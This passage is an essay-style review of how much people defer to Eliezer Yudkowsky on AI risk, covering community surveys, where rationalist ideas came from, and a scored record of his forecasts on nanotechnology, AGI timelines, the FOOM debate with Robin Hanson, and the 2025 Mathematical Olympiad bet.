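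In judging how well Yudkowsky's arguments persuade capable people, those who studied his case and rejected parts of it matter as much as Soares does. The best known is Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has argued with Yudkowsky at length. He accepts many of Yudkowsky's claims about the importance of the problem and rejects many others. Nobody has yet counted both men and everyone else who looked seriously at the arguments and reached a view.

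### Arguments without his name

The history of Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, comes fairly close to testing whether Yudkowsky's views spread through argument or trust. Gwern Branwen, a writer who has followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, recounted it in the same discussion, drawing on Karnofsky's own retrospective. When Karnofsky first encountered MIRI's ideas in 2007, he found them interesting but didn't think there was a problem. He later argued that developers could avoid the danger by building AI as a tool instead of an agent that pursues goals, but eventually abandoned that view too. He had assumed that AI experts had strong replies to MIRI which they hadn't bothered to publish. After moving to San Francisco and talking to them, he found that they had hardly thought about the issue.

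Karnofsky also recalled skimming Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before its release. He thought its message was very similar to the one MIRI had been promoting "without much success", but stated more clearly and carefully. Bostrom's version did better, as you would expect if the arguments mattered more than Yudkowsky's name. One critic claimed that the way Yudkowsky's circle presented the case had lost it about four years of Karnofsky's support.

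The comparison is imperfect because Bostrom's book was also clearer than MIRI's writing and came from an Oxford philosopher. Branwen called it Yudkowsky's work "with the serial numbers filed off and an Oxford logo added". Some readers who would never have deferred to a man without a degree may have deferred to Bostrom because he was at Oxford.

Some of the ideas people associate with Yudkowsky came to him from others. One commenter cited a message Bostrom sent him in December 1998, on a mailing list for people interested in future technology. Yudkowsky had argued for letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Bostrom answered that an AI could be highly intelligent without having any motive to act morally. This was an early version of what researchers now call the orthogonality thesis, which became a central part of MIRI's case. Another commenter was surprised to find that Bostrom,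 in turn, had taken several terms in his chapter on the speed of an intelligence explosion from Yudkowsky's earlier posts. When two people agree because they spent years exchanging ideas, it is hard to tell which of them a later reader is following.

### "Death with Dignity" as a test

If "Death with Dignity" alarmed people without giving them new arguments, as Garfinkel holds, it looks like a natural experiment on trust.

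Bensinger disagreed. He pointed out that the post followed the late-2021 conversations, which ran to hundreds of thousands of words, and more than fifteen years of earlier writing, so readers already had plenty of arguments to consider. Yudkowsky had been saying similar things about p(doom) since September. Bensinger also thought the post contained something new, mostly advice on how to behave when the odds are poor. In it, Yudkowsky warned against rationalising, basing plans too early on convenient assumptions, and abandoning ethical limits out of desperation.

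Another commenter asked how many people with views like Yudkowsky's had read those conversations, which were very long, badly organised and had no summaries. "AGI Ruin" was much easier to read but came out two months after "Death with Dignity". Someone else thought Bensinger was answering too strong a claim, since few people defer with no arguments in mind. More often, this commenter said, they read arguments on both sides and then accept Yudkowsky's weighing of them because of his status, his confidence, his emotive style, or his references to complicated mental models that he doesn't fully explain.

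Bensinger's point about timing is a problem for his own explanation. Readers who had followed the arguments through the autumn and found them convincing should have been alarmed before April, and those who hadn't followed them can't have been reacting to them. Some people may have read the conversations and only realized in April how bad Yudkowsky thought things were, but they would have been responding to his conclusion, which is close to what Garfinkel says happened. The remaining possibility is that the post led people to look up the older arguments for the first time, and they were then convinced by them.

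Garfinkel's inference also has a gap, because a famous author gets more readers. Suppose 10,000 people read Yudkowsky's post and it badly frightened 5% of them, or 500 people. If an unknown writer had published the same text, perhaps 500 people would have read it and the same 5%, or 25 people, would have been badly frightened. The reaction would be twenty times smaller even though readers responded in the same way. The size of the reaction therefore shows that Yudkowsky's name draws attention, but doesn't by itself show that readers believed him because of who he is.

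Separating the two would have required asking readers for their p(doom) before and after the post, along with what else they had read, or showing the same text to different people under different names. Without that, there are only impressions. One commenter thought that many overly trusting people had changed their minds a lot after "Death with Dignity" and "AGI Ruin", and that others then copied them by averaging the conclusions around them, weighted by seniority, forum votes and "vibes". A newcomer to effective altruism had wondered why so few people challenged the very confident predictions of doom, and had assumed the reason was "reverence and fealty" towards Yudkowsky. Trust in him probably explains some of the reaction, since even Bensinger objected mainly to the idea that it explained everything, but there is no good way to estimate how much from this episode.

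### What the surveys show

Bensinger's 2021 survey of people working on AI risk got 44 responses, only five of them from people who identified themselves as MIRI researchers. He and others noted in the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that two of the five gave probabilities of around 96–98%. One commenter guessed from the style of a written answer that Yudkowsky was one of the two. Bensinger said the survey was anonymous and he didn't know. The commenter also remembered somebody at MIRI writing that most of its researchers did not put p(doom) above 90%. Bensinger was very uncertain how many did.

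Five answers are too few to conclude much about the institute, and they weren't a random sample, because most of the staff chose not to answer. Even in a random sample, two out of five would be unsurprising whether 15% or 75% of MIRI's researchers held such extreme views. The survey does suggest that not all of MIRI's researchers shared Yudkowsky's near-certainty. As a group they gave much higher estimates than the other respondents, but good arguments, deference, selection and social pressure would each produce that gap.

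*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports a survey of 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. In October 2022, six months after "Death with Dignity", they said whom they deferred to most, second most and third most about when advanced AI would arrive. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had written a long report on the question. Each was named at least twice as often as anyone else. Yudkowsky was in a middle group with Christiano, Karnofsky and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Weighting first choices more heavily changed the order slightly but not the general picture.

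This is some evidence against the idea that everyone takes their views from Yudkowsky. Clarke also tried grouping people whose views rest on similar assumptions, and put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together in an Open Philanthropy cluster. On this subject, at least, Yudkowsky was not the only major influence.

But the question was about dates, and Yudkowsky has generally refused to name years because he thinks putting numbers on his intuitions about timing would make them worse. Someone who relied on him completely for the chance of catastrophe would still have needed to get a date from somebody else. He could have ranked much higher in a survey about that chance, but nobody seems to have run one.

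Clarke listed other limits of the survey. Anyone could take part, so the respondents probably weren't typical even of forum users. Respondents didn't say how much weight they gave each person. It's also unclear how much work a person must do on an argument before the conclusion counts as their own view rather than deference. Clarke had expected fewer people to name themselves, and suspected that some did so because having your own view is "cool". One commenter suggested that the survey measured whom people *claim* to defer to. Clarke also suspected that some of the people named less often were deferring to those named more often, in which case the results understate how much deference there was.

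People who answer "themselves" may still be deferring to someone else. Benson-Tilsen could have given that answer in 2016, because he had an explanation for his work that he understood and believed. Clarke had earlier suggested, in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, that people should say openly when they are relying on someone. They might say, for instance, that they just defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about timelines the most. Few people talk like this, but it would make later surveys much easier to interpret.

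Garfinkel cited another survey, of researchers at a dozen organisations including MIRI. Most of them gave less weight to the kind of catastrophe in Yudkowsky's early arguments than they had when they entered the field. This is roughly what would happen if newcomers absorbed Yudkowsky's view and then examined it for themselves. Branwen objected that they might have come to take other catastrophes more seriously, which would lower the first one's relative weight even if nobody had decided that Yudkowsky was wrong. Either way, these researchers were willing to revise their initial views.

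### Ideas that came from elsewhere

Yudkowsky's defenders sometimes credit him with the community's habits of thought as well as its views on AI. In the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, one defender argued that he deserved more credit than any other individual for the norms of stating probabilities, making bets and paying attention to forecasting track records, and guessed that the community wouldn't have had such a culture without him.

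A critic replied that work on betting and forecasting predated the Sequences, which Yudkowsky began in 2006. Robin Hanson wrote about betting on scientific theories in 1990 and about prediction markets in 1996, when Yudkowsky was a teenager. The Long Now Foundation had a public betting site by 2003, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock published *Expert Political Judgment*, his study of how badly experts forecast, in 2005. The critic thought these ideas would have reached effective altruists anyway, through economists who knew Hanson or through Jason Matheny. Matheny had worked at the Oxford institute where Hanson was an affiliate, and later ran the project that led to Tetlock's work on "superforecasting".

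The defender looked through online discussions from 1996 to 1999, found many familiar names in them, and withdrew the claim that the culture depended on Yudkowsky. The defender still thought Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to establish it. This view is sensible, because the dates of the discussions bear only on who invented a practice, not on who got a few thousand people to adopt it.

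Several effective altruists described how they had come across rationalist ideas. One had never read the Sequences and had learned to state numerical probabilities almost entirely from Tetlock and the economist Bryan Caplan. This person thought rationalists overestimate their influence on the wider movement, and named the statistician Nate Silver as a bigger influence than Yudkowsky. Another had discovered Yudkowsky through Hanson, though the defender thought it was more common to discover Hanson through Yudkowsky. Garfinkel had learned about Bayesian reasoning, research on cognitive biases and several other "rationalist" ideas from college courses and popular books before he came across either community.

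A philosopher added that such ideas were ordinary in the university departments where effective altruism began. John Broome, an economist turned philosopher who wrote influential work on expected utility, co-supervised the doctoral theses of two of the movement's founders, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Before Ord and MacAskill had met, Broome advised MacAskill to contact Ord.

These stories come from people who chose to comment on a post critical of Yudkowsky, so they can't show what share of effective altruists he influenced. They are also better evidence about effective altruists than about rationalists, whose community the Sequences brought together. They mostly concern general methods of reasoning, which many people had taught before him. One commenter wrote that Bayesian reasoning, human biases and utilitarianism were already familiar before LessWrong, which mainly supplied people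 who could describe them well. To the same commenter, the risk from AI and Yudkowsky's kind of decision theory did seem original to the site, and both took a long time to accept.

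## His forecasts and how they turned out

Some people trust Yudkowsky about AI because they think he has been right before. This is hard to check. He has written an enormous amount but made few forecasts with both a date and a probability, so scoring them often depends on how somebody reads an old essay. The result also depends on which cases are chosen. Garfinkel picked the ones in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* to illustrate a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions, and wrote that a more complete survey "would surely give a more positive impression". The table includes several cases he left out.

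| Made | Forecast or claim | Status | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | Molecular nanotechnology arrives by about 2010 | Resolved | Wrong |
| 1999–2000 | Self-improving AI arrives around 2020 at current rates of progress | Resolved | Too early by at least six years |
| 2001 | His institute's AI passes human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Resolved | Wrong |
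| 2008 | The Cyc project will not lead to real machine intelligence | Resolved | Right |
| 2008 | AI comes before software copies of human brains | Partly resolved | Almost certainly right |
| 2008 | AI systems will find it hard to share what they have learned | Partly resolved | Looks wrong |
| 2008–2013 | Algorithms matter far more than computing power | Partly resolved | Looks mostly wrong, though some dispute this |
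| 2008–2011 | A small team's AI suddenly leaps ahead of the whole world | Partly resolved | The small team looks unlikely; the leap is still open |
| 2021 | At least a 16% chance that AI can win Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | Resolved | It happened, and Paul Christiano had said 8% |
| 2021 | AGI probably arrives well before 2050 | Unresolved | Looks good so far |
| 2022 | A superintelligence built with present methods kills everyone | Unresolved | Nobody has built one |

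### Nanotechnology

In a 1999 essay that Garfinkel quotes, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that assemble things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He noted that Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea, was by then suggesting about 2013. Yudkowsky was impressed by recent laboratory work, especially microscopes that could move single atoms and make them bond.

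In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) gave a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020 and a 65% chance that it would arrive between 2007 and 2015, with 2012 as the midpoint. He then said that news of breakthroughs and investment had moved his midpoint to 2010 or earlier. He assumed that progress would continue at its current rate and that no superhuman AI would come first. Neither superhuman AI nor the nanotechnology Drexler described had arrived by the end of 2020, so the outcome fell outside his 95% range. A well-calibrated forecaster misses one such range in twenty, so this miss alone doesn't prove much about his calibration, but it does show that he moved his midpoint in the wrong direction.

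The numbers also undermine an excuse he offered later. In December 2021 he wrote an essay, partly as a dialogue, whose characters discuss "a certain teenaged futurist" who predicted in 1999 that nanotechnological war would come before 2015. One character mocks the futurist for not giving a probability distribution. Yudkowsky's own character replies that almost nobody did so in 1999, and gives the futurist some credit for being wrong so plainly that he could notice it. But Yudkowsky already knew the technique by 1 January 2000, when he published the plan with the ranges above and a remark that beliefs belong in "curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties".

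He was less sure about extinction than about the date. He projected that if nobody intervened, nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world. He expected powerful organisations to race to develop military uses of nanotechnology and then blackmail or attack each other, though he admitted that he found the details hard to picture. He thought most people would probably die, and saw "a significant probability" that nobody would survive. To improve the odds, he proposed designing space stations in advance where some people could live through the war.

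Because the technology never arrived, Yudkowsky's forecast of its timing failed, but his forecast of its effects on the world remains untested. Even his defenders accept that the timing forecast was wrong, though some think it should no longer count. One compared it to the silly opinions people hold in high school and pointed out that Yudkowsky's website disowns everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. Garfinkel replied that few people that age conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then start an organisation to deal with it.

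### The plan to build AI by 2010

*The Plan to Singularity* gives a target date for AI and a separate forecast. Yudkowsky set the target at 2010 because he wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology, but he wrote that this was "not the most likely date". He expected success around 2020 if AI research continued at its then-current rate. When he announced the plan on a mailing list, he said the target was 2010 "assuming we get started soon".

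By 2001 the institute had turned the target into a forecast. Its best guess was that its own AI would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel quotes these dates but leaves out the next sentence, where the institute called the estimate "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels". The omission matters a bit because Yudkowsky thought he would have a reasonable chance of finishing in 2005 if somebody gave him a hundred million dollars a year, and nobody gave him anything close to that. Still, a range that runs to 2020 allows plenty of time for slow fundraising, and the institute never built such an AI.

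His confidence had grown partly because he thought he understood the problem better. The original plan called for an open-source project and an industry of companies improving the software. After founding the institute in July 2000, he added a note that a private research team might manage with far fewer resources. In *What's in store for 2008?*, a message to a mailing list in early 2001, Yudkowsky explained that he had also cut his estimate of the hardware required. Neurons fire only about 200 times a second, so a brain needs an enormous number of them working in parallel to do what a fast chip could do in sequence. On this basis he lowered his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000. In the same message he wrote that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected.

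The institute also planned a programming language called Flare, which was supposed to make AI easier to write. Its 2001 documentation promised "concepts in Flare that have never been seen before" and predicted that people who just learned to read Flare would think about programming differently. Garfinkel isn't certain that Yudkowsky wrote this text. Flare never caught on.

"Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" (LOGI) was Yudkowsky's theory of how the parts of a mind fit together. By 2005 he was telling prospective programmers that the institute would use a deeper theory that had replaced it, and that a few brilliant people might be enough to build the AI. Garfinkel counts this as another case of Yudkowsky overrating his own insights, but concedes that he hasn't read LOGI properly. His main reason is that he knows of no promising later work that builds on this line of research.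 That is good evidence that the theory wasn't useful, but weaker evidence that it was false, since the institute never built the system that would have tested it.

The 2020 date has a better reputation. One defender in the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argued that in 2000, predicting AGI by 2020 was aggressive but not crazy, because computing could have advanced faster and more talent could have gone into AI. Yudkowsky looks good now compared with people who expected AI to take a century or thought it would never matter. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. But no AI could do this in 2020, and none has yet redesigned itself into something vastly smarter than people, which is what he predicted.

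He also expected a different kind of AI. In the plan, he rejected the idea that a mind could come from "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". He thought programmers would have to write a tremendous amount of brilliant design into it by hand. Modern language models come from an approach much closer to the one he rejected. He deserves some credit for the date, but it gives little reason to trust the reasoning behind it.

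### The debate with Robin Hanson

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued on their shared blog in 2008 about what would happen once machines could improve machines. They debated in person in 2011, and both wrote more about it up to 2013. Both expected the economy to grow far faster than it does now. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could improve itself enough to get far ahead of everyone else within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected many AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together, with nobody getting very far ahead.

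At the live debate, Yudkowsky said he usually pictured a small team of programmers who have some deep new insights, go down into a basement, and write an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He called this "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed from somebody else.

Garfinkel's most startling example from the debate is about economic growth. He writes that Yudkowsky suggested output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude, a factor of a hundred quintillion, in little more than a week once the AI had nanotechnology. But Hanson had proposed the number, and Yudkowsky's reply, which Garfinkel gives in a footnote, began by saying that it "doesn't sound right" except perhaps at the very end of the process. Yudkowsky suggested some number of years to bring the AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology,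 then several more. Garfinkel thinks the forecast is extreme even if you halve the number of orders of magnitude and allow for a delay. He's right, but readers who skip the footnote will miss that Yudkowsky allowed years for the first stage.

Yudkowsky had several reasons for expecting a few insights to be enough. A person's genome fits in less than a gigabyte, so the instructions for building a brain can't be very long. The brain didn't look that complicated to him compared with, say, an operating system. Chimpanzees have nearly the same brain design as humans but do no science, which suggested to him that small design changes can make an enormous difference. And evolution, a very simple process, had produced the human mind.

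Garfinkel replies to the point about genomes that even if ten million lines of code were enough to produce a system as capable as a person, computing power could still be the main obstacle, because a short program can take a huge amount of computation to run. This is roughly how things have gone. The code that defines a modern language model is short, but training one occupies a data centre for months. Yudkowsky had good evidence that the program might be simple, but he inferred too much from it about how much computation would be needed.

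*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews the debate's predictions one by one, about fifteen years after it began. The reviewer scores each prediction by judging whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's readers would have been more surprised by what happened next. Yudkowsky clearly wins on Cyc, a project to build an AI by entering millions of facts by hand. Hanson thought Cyc was promising, while Yudkowsky dismissed nearly all of it as "bogus" because the program didn't understand the words it stored. Yudkowsky also does better on whether AI would come before "ems", which are software copies of scanned human brains. Hanson thought ems were slightly more likely to come first, and they still seem as distant as they did in 2008. The reviewer gives Yudkowsky only a little credit for this, because both men admitted they were very unsure about the dates.

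Hanson's forecasts were better on the remaining points. Yudkowsky thought that AIs would struggle to share what they had learned, because every research group built its system differently and even two identical programs would each develop their own concepts. For the same reasons, he expected an improvement to one AI to be of little use to another. Hanson replied that young technologies always come in a wide variety of designs and then converge. AI designs did converge, mostly on a kind of neural network called the transformer. Researchers now routinely reuse parts of one trained network in another, and a better transformer helps with speech, images and text alike.

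The reviewer concludes that Hanson probably did slightly better overall, but could see a case for anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson, depending on how much each topic matters.

Computing power is the most important of the disputed topics. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps from 1996. This claim is unresolved because it concerns what the best possible program could do, and nobody has that program. His expectations about how AI would develop are easier to judge. He wrote that AI would be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware", although he couldn't rule out some large agency using huge amounts of hardware from the start. Hanson thought that AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough to use old methods more vigorously. The reviewer points to AlexNet, the image-recognition network that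 started the deep learning boom in 2012. It stood out mainly because its makers used graphics chips to train a much bigger network than they otherwise could have. Over the next eight years, the computing power used in such projects doubled about every six months.

Several readers disputed this verdict. Algorithms have improved quickly too, and you can't just run a method from 2010 on modern chips and expect it to work. One reader argued that researchers' time had been the real limit for most of the period. Another asked whether the people of 2008 would have got further with a shipment of modern chips or with the research papers of the following fifteen years. The answer isn't obvious. But Yudkowsky had claimed that algorithms would dominate, whereas a later comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* put the split between algorithms and hardware at about half and half, even on the models most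 favourable to him.

Hanson also made large errors. He predicted that AIs able to read and use Cyc would be feasible well before AIs that could read ordinary human writing. He also called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Language models refuted the first prediction and have made the second look very bad. Neither man foresaw deep learning, so if either was more accurate about computing power, his theory was only the less wrong of the two.

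Yudkowsky says that events have borne out his views better than Hanson's. Christiano doesn't think Yudkowsky has "an unambiguous upper hand". He thinks Yudkowsky had the better general outlook on AI, particularly on whether it would come from general methods or from many specialised ones, and he finds Hanson's very long timelines hard to take seriously. But he thinks Hanson looks better on whether a small group could suddenly take over the world. By 2022 AI projects already cost billions of dollars, and success seemed to depend more and more on scale and engineering.

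The defender of the 2020 forecast, arguing with Christiano, thought that teams of five to ten could still push the field forward. The defender recalled that OpenAI had perhaps thirty employees when it released the language model GPT-2, and perhaps sixty when it released GPT-3. Christiano accepted that fewer than ten people had built GPT-2, but said that it was "very far from taking over the world". The leading companies have since become much bigger. A small group may still find an important new method, but it would also have to obtain more computing power than a basement can hold.

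Bensinger thinks most of this evidence is beside the point. He expects the great leap to come when somebody invents AGI, which nobody had done when he wrote in 2022. An invention starts working at a particular time, and the first version may already be far better than anything natural, just as the first aeroplanes could carry more than any bird. So he thinks steady progress on narrower systems is weak evidence of what AGI will do. His position is consistent, but if the years since 2008 were uninformative about fast takeoff, they can't have shown that Yudkowsky was right about it either.

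Yudkowsky was right that AI would start to improve AI, and that this would matter a great deal. But so far it has happened over years and at several large companies at once, with vast data centres and with people still directing much of the work. That is closer to what Hanson described than to what Yudkowsky forecast, and closest to what Christiano expected in 2022. Progress could still speed up into a fast takeoff, so the central disagreement remains unresolved.

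### AlphaGo and language models

Yudkowsky has criticised other forecasters for being "caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2". AlphaGo is the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. He suggested that people who rely on trends and reference classes are repeatedly surprised by such advances.

Christiano thought this was backwards, at least about himself. In 2013 he had extended a graph of Go programs' strength and concluded that they would beat the best humans within a few years. He remembers Yudkowsky giving this a lower probability because he thought it would need some new insight. He also remembers that when AlphaGo played its five-game match, Yudkowsky was more confident than he was that one side would win every game. AlphaGo won four to one. Christiano also says that inside OpenAI he had given at least a 25%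 chance that making language models bigger would work as well as it did, whereas Yudkowsky sounded sceptical in public.

Christiano didn't expect these recollections to persuade anyone else, because he hadn't published the forecasts at the time. But they are about as good as the evidence on the other side, since Yudkowsky hadn't published probabilities for these events either. Yudkowsky's defenders sometimes say that AlphaGo changed his mind, and that by 2016 he had accepted that deep learning works. If so, he accepted this earlier than many people did, but he learned it from the results like everyone else.

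### The Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky's best-documented forecast is about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high-school students with six very hard problems. In November 2021 he and Christiano looked for a disagreement that events would soon settle, and found it surprisingly hard to find one. They eventually chose the question of whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives their final probabilities as below 8% for Christiano and above 16% for Yudkowsky.

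Christiano had changed his estimate before that. He started very low, at one point saying less than 4% for the end of 2025, and raised his estimate after looking at old problems and at how many points a gold medal requires. Yudkowsky said "at least 16%" but added that he would have to look into it before saying how much more. His forecast did not require the AI to be open-source, because he was predicting what AI could do, not whether a company would publish it. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, records another ambiguity, which is that Yudkowsky had said the end of 2025 while Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest.

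Shortly before the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that no AI had yet reached a gold-medal score, although Google's AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems the year before. OpenAI and Google then both announced that their AIs had solved five problems, enough for gold. The Manifold market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it.

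Christiano had said in advance how much credit he thought Yudkowsky should get if an AI won gold. Yudkowsky gave the event twice the probability that Christiano did, so by a strict application of probability theory, someone who had trusted them equally would now trust Yudkowsky's model twice as much as Christiano's. Christiano called this one "bit" of credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% probability of that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano first proposed literally doubling the weight given to Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky won, but backed away from this because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully. One reader suggested multiplying the weight by 1.05 instead.

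The smaller adjustment seems more reasonable. Both men thought that gold probably wouldn't happen, and a reader who said 30% in the comments did better than either of them. Christiano guessed at the time that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%, so Yudkowsky could do better than Christiano without doing better than most of the field. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, while Yudkowsky gave no number. That forecast seems to have turned out well for Christiano, because both companies' systems failed on the sixth problem.

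But Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard" (fast) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. So the result did favour Yudkowsky's general view that progress comes in jumps that are hard to foresee. It is also the only case in the table where he and a serious opponent wrote down numbers before the event and Yudkowsky won.

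### Jotto's complaint about Metaculus

In spring 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their estimate for the arrival of an early form of general AI about five years closer. On 18 April Yudkowsky commented on Twitter that a slightly better reasoner spends life watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" toward views the reasoner reached six years earlier. He wondered what the site's forecast would look like in another three years. In May the estimated date moved closer again after DeepMind released Gato, a single network that could chat, play games and control a robot. Yudkowsky wrote that Gato hadn't changed his own view, and that other people needed strange inputs to reach conclusions they could have worked out for themselves.

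Jotto (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, objected that Yudkowsky was mocking people who publish scored forecasts while publishing none himself. Jotto argued that forecasters earn prestige by recording their predictions in advance, defining them clearly enough that everyone can agree on the outcome, attaching probabilities, and making enough of them to rule out luck. By this standard, a claim to have won the debate with Hanson is only an opinion after the fact. Jotto compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession without saying when, then takes credit whenever the market falls.

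The post originally said that Yudkowsky had claimed a great forecasting record. A reader pointed out that none of the quotations contained such a claim, and Jotto changed "claimed" to "implied". Yudkowsky answered that his question about the next three years had implied another drop, and that he counted the drop in May as a successful advance prediction, "if something of a meta one".

His critics weren't impressed, with good reason, because an estimate that moves around a lot will probably fall by five years at some point in any three-year period. One critic predicted, at 80% and 85%, that Metaculus's date for general AI would both fall and rise by five years within three years. Both happened within months. The date went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September, and later back to 2038. Another reader, who had forecast on the question about an early form of general AI, gave an innocent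 explanation for the reaction to Gato. The question required one system to do a strange mixture of tasks, and this forecaster had doubted that anyone would bother to build it. That doubt ended when DeepMind built one, so the forecaster moved from 2034 to 2026 without having learned much about AI in general.

Bensinger defended Yudkowsky on narrower grounds, saying that someone can think Metaculus is wrong on one very hard question without being a better forecaster in general, just as a physicist can disagree with the site about physics. Bensinger at first thought Yudkowsky had made no statement in advance, but later found one from December 2021, in which Yudkowsky wrote that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median date for AGI "well before 2050". A related Metaculus forecast then moved from 2052 to 2035. Bensinger called this evidence very small, since "well before 2050" isn't a full forecast.

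It deserves a little more weight today, because expectations have continued to move toward Yudkowsky's. But Jotto's main complaint stands. In the same passage, Yudkowsky dismissed naming particular years as "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". Jotto replied that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that untested intuitions may be bad without anyone finding out.

Yudkowsky made the 2050 remark while criticising Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines. Cotra had estimated when AI developers could afford enough computing power to train a transformative AI, using several "biological anchors" such as the computation a brain performs in a lifetime. Her median estimate was about 2050. Yudkowsky replied that the computation a brain needs is a poor guide to what an AI needs, because the two work so differently, and he called this style of forecast "the trick that never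 works".

Yudkowsky was probably right that 2050 was too late, and Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022. His judgment of the method has held up less well. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who made similar comparisons decades earlier, was too optimistic about dates, but the AI boom arrived at roughly the amount of computing power he had pointed to. Christiano added that anyone who says a method doesn't work has to say what works better, and Yudkowsky's own early dates for AI hadn't worked better.

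A reader of Jotto's post also noted in Yudkowsky's favour that he bought stocks on 23 March 2020, the day the market reached its low for the year. It was the only time the reader knew of him trying to time the market. The purchase was a real success, although people wouldn't be retelling it if he had bought a month earlier.

### Claims that events haven't settled

Garfinkel also lists two cases in which he thinks Yudkowsky overrated an argument. Yudkowsky later recalled that by the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, and he wrote as though the argument for it were rigorous. Garfinkel thinks it had large gaps, because it relied on a fast takeoff that nobody had properly defended. The defender of the 2020 forecast denies that the argument ever required a fast takeoff. The defender thinks it makes little difference whether AI takes a week or four years to go far beyond humans,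 and that Yudkowsky may even have been underconfident. Nothing that has happened so far shows which of them is right.

The other case concerns coherence arguments, which Yudkowsky used in a 2016 introduction to AI risk to support the idea that advanced AIs will pursue goals. If someone's preferences are inconsistent in certain ways, a trader can offer them a series of deals that each look attractive but together leave them with less money and nothing gained. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few consistency rules acts as if maximising the average value of some quantity, called utility.

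Rohin Shah objected that the theorem doesn't by itself imply that an AI would be dangerous, because any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function, including one that assigns the highest utility to whatever the system does. Garfinkel at first treated this as a refutation of Yudkowsky. Shah then added a clarification in the discussion, and the defender argued that Yudkowsky had never claimed the theorem was enough on its own. The example shouldn't count as a failed prediction, since Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky could be read more favourably and said he might drop it on further reflection.

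People on both sides also cite Yudkowsky's confidence about quantum mechanics. In the Sequences he argued that the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, is clearly correct. Physicists still disagree about it, and in ordinary experiments its predictions match those of the standard textbook account. No result has shown whether he was right, so the example is evidence only of his confidence.

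People could one day check some of the forecasts. When he and Christiano were looking for bets, Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. These included the world economy doubling in a four-year period before the world ends, and somebody spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth but doubted that anyone would spend $10 trillion on one model before the danger from AI arrived. They never agreed on terms, partly because Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until just before the end of the world.

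Yudkowsky has one bet on the end of the world, with the economist Bryan Caplan. In 2017 Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Jotto praised him for making the bet. The terms are weak evidence of how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is, because he got the money first. The bet works like a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which even someone who saw no chance of one might accept.

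## Whether a mixed record is a reason to defer less

A person can accept that Yudkowsky has made some good forecasts and some terrible ones, and still think he deserves more trust about AI than anybody else. In June 2022 Garfinkel argued that he doesn't. Put into steps, the argument of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* is roughly this:

1. People give Yudkowsky's risk estimates extra weight because he has studied the subject for so long and came up with many of the early arguments.
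2. His record of forecasting technology is mixed at best, and it leans towards dramatic predictions made with too much confidence.
3. He has not visibly learned from his misses.
4. So his estimates deserve no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

The fourth step follows only if the second and third outweigh the first, and Garfinkel later conceded that he had done little to show this. He was writing for people who have followed the AI debate a little and will defer to well-known people whether they mean to or not, which he thinks describes most of the community. Anyone who has worked through the arguments in depth has less reason to defer, and so less use for a track record.

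Garfinkel put the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He therefore had a view of his own to defend, though he said he was not claiming a good record as a forecaster.

### The choice of examples

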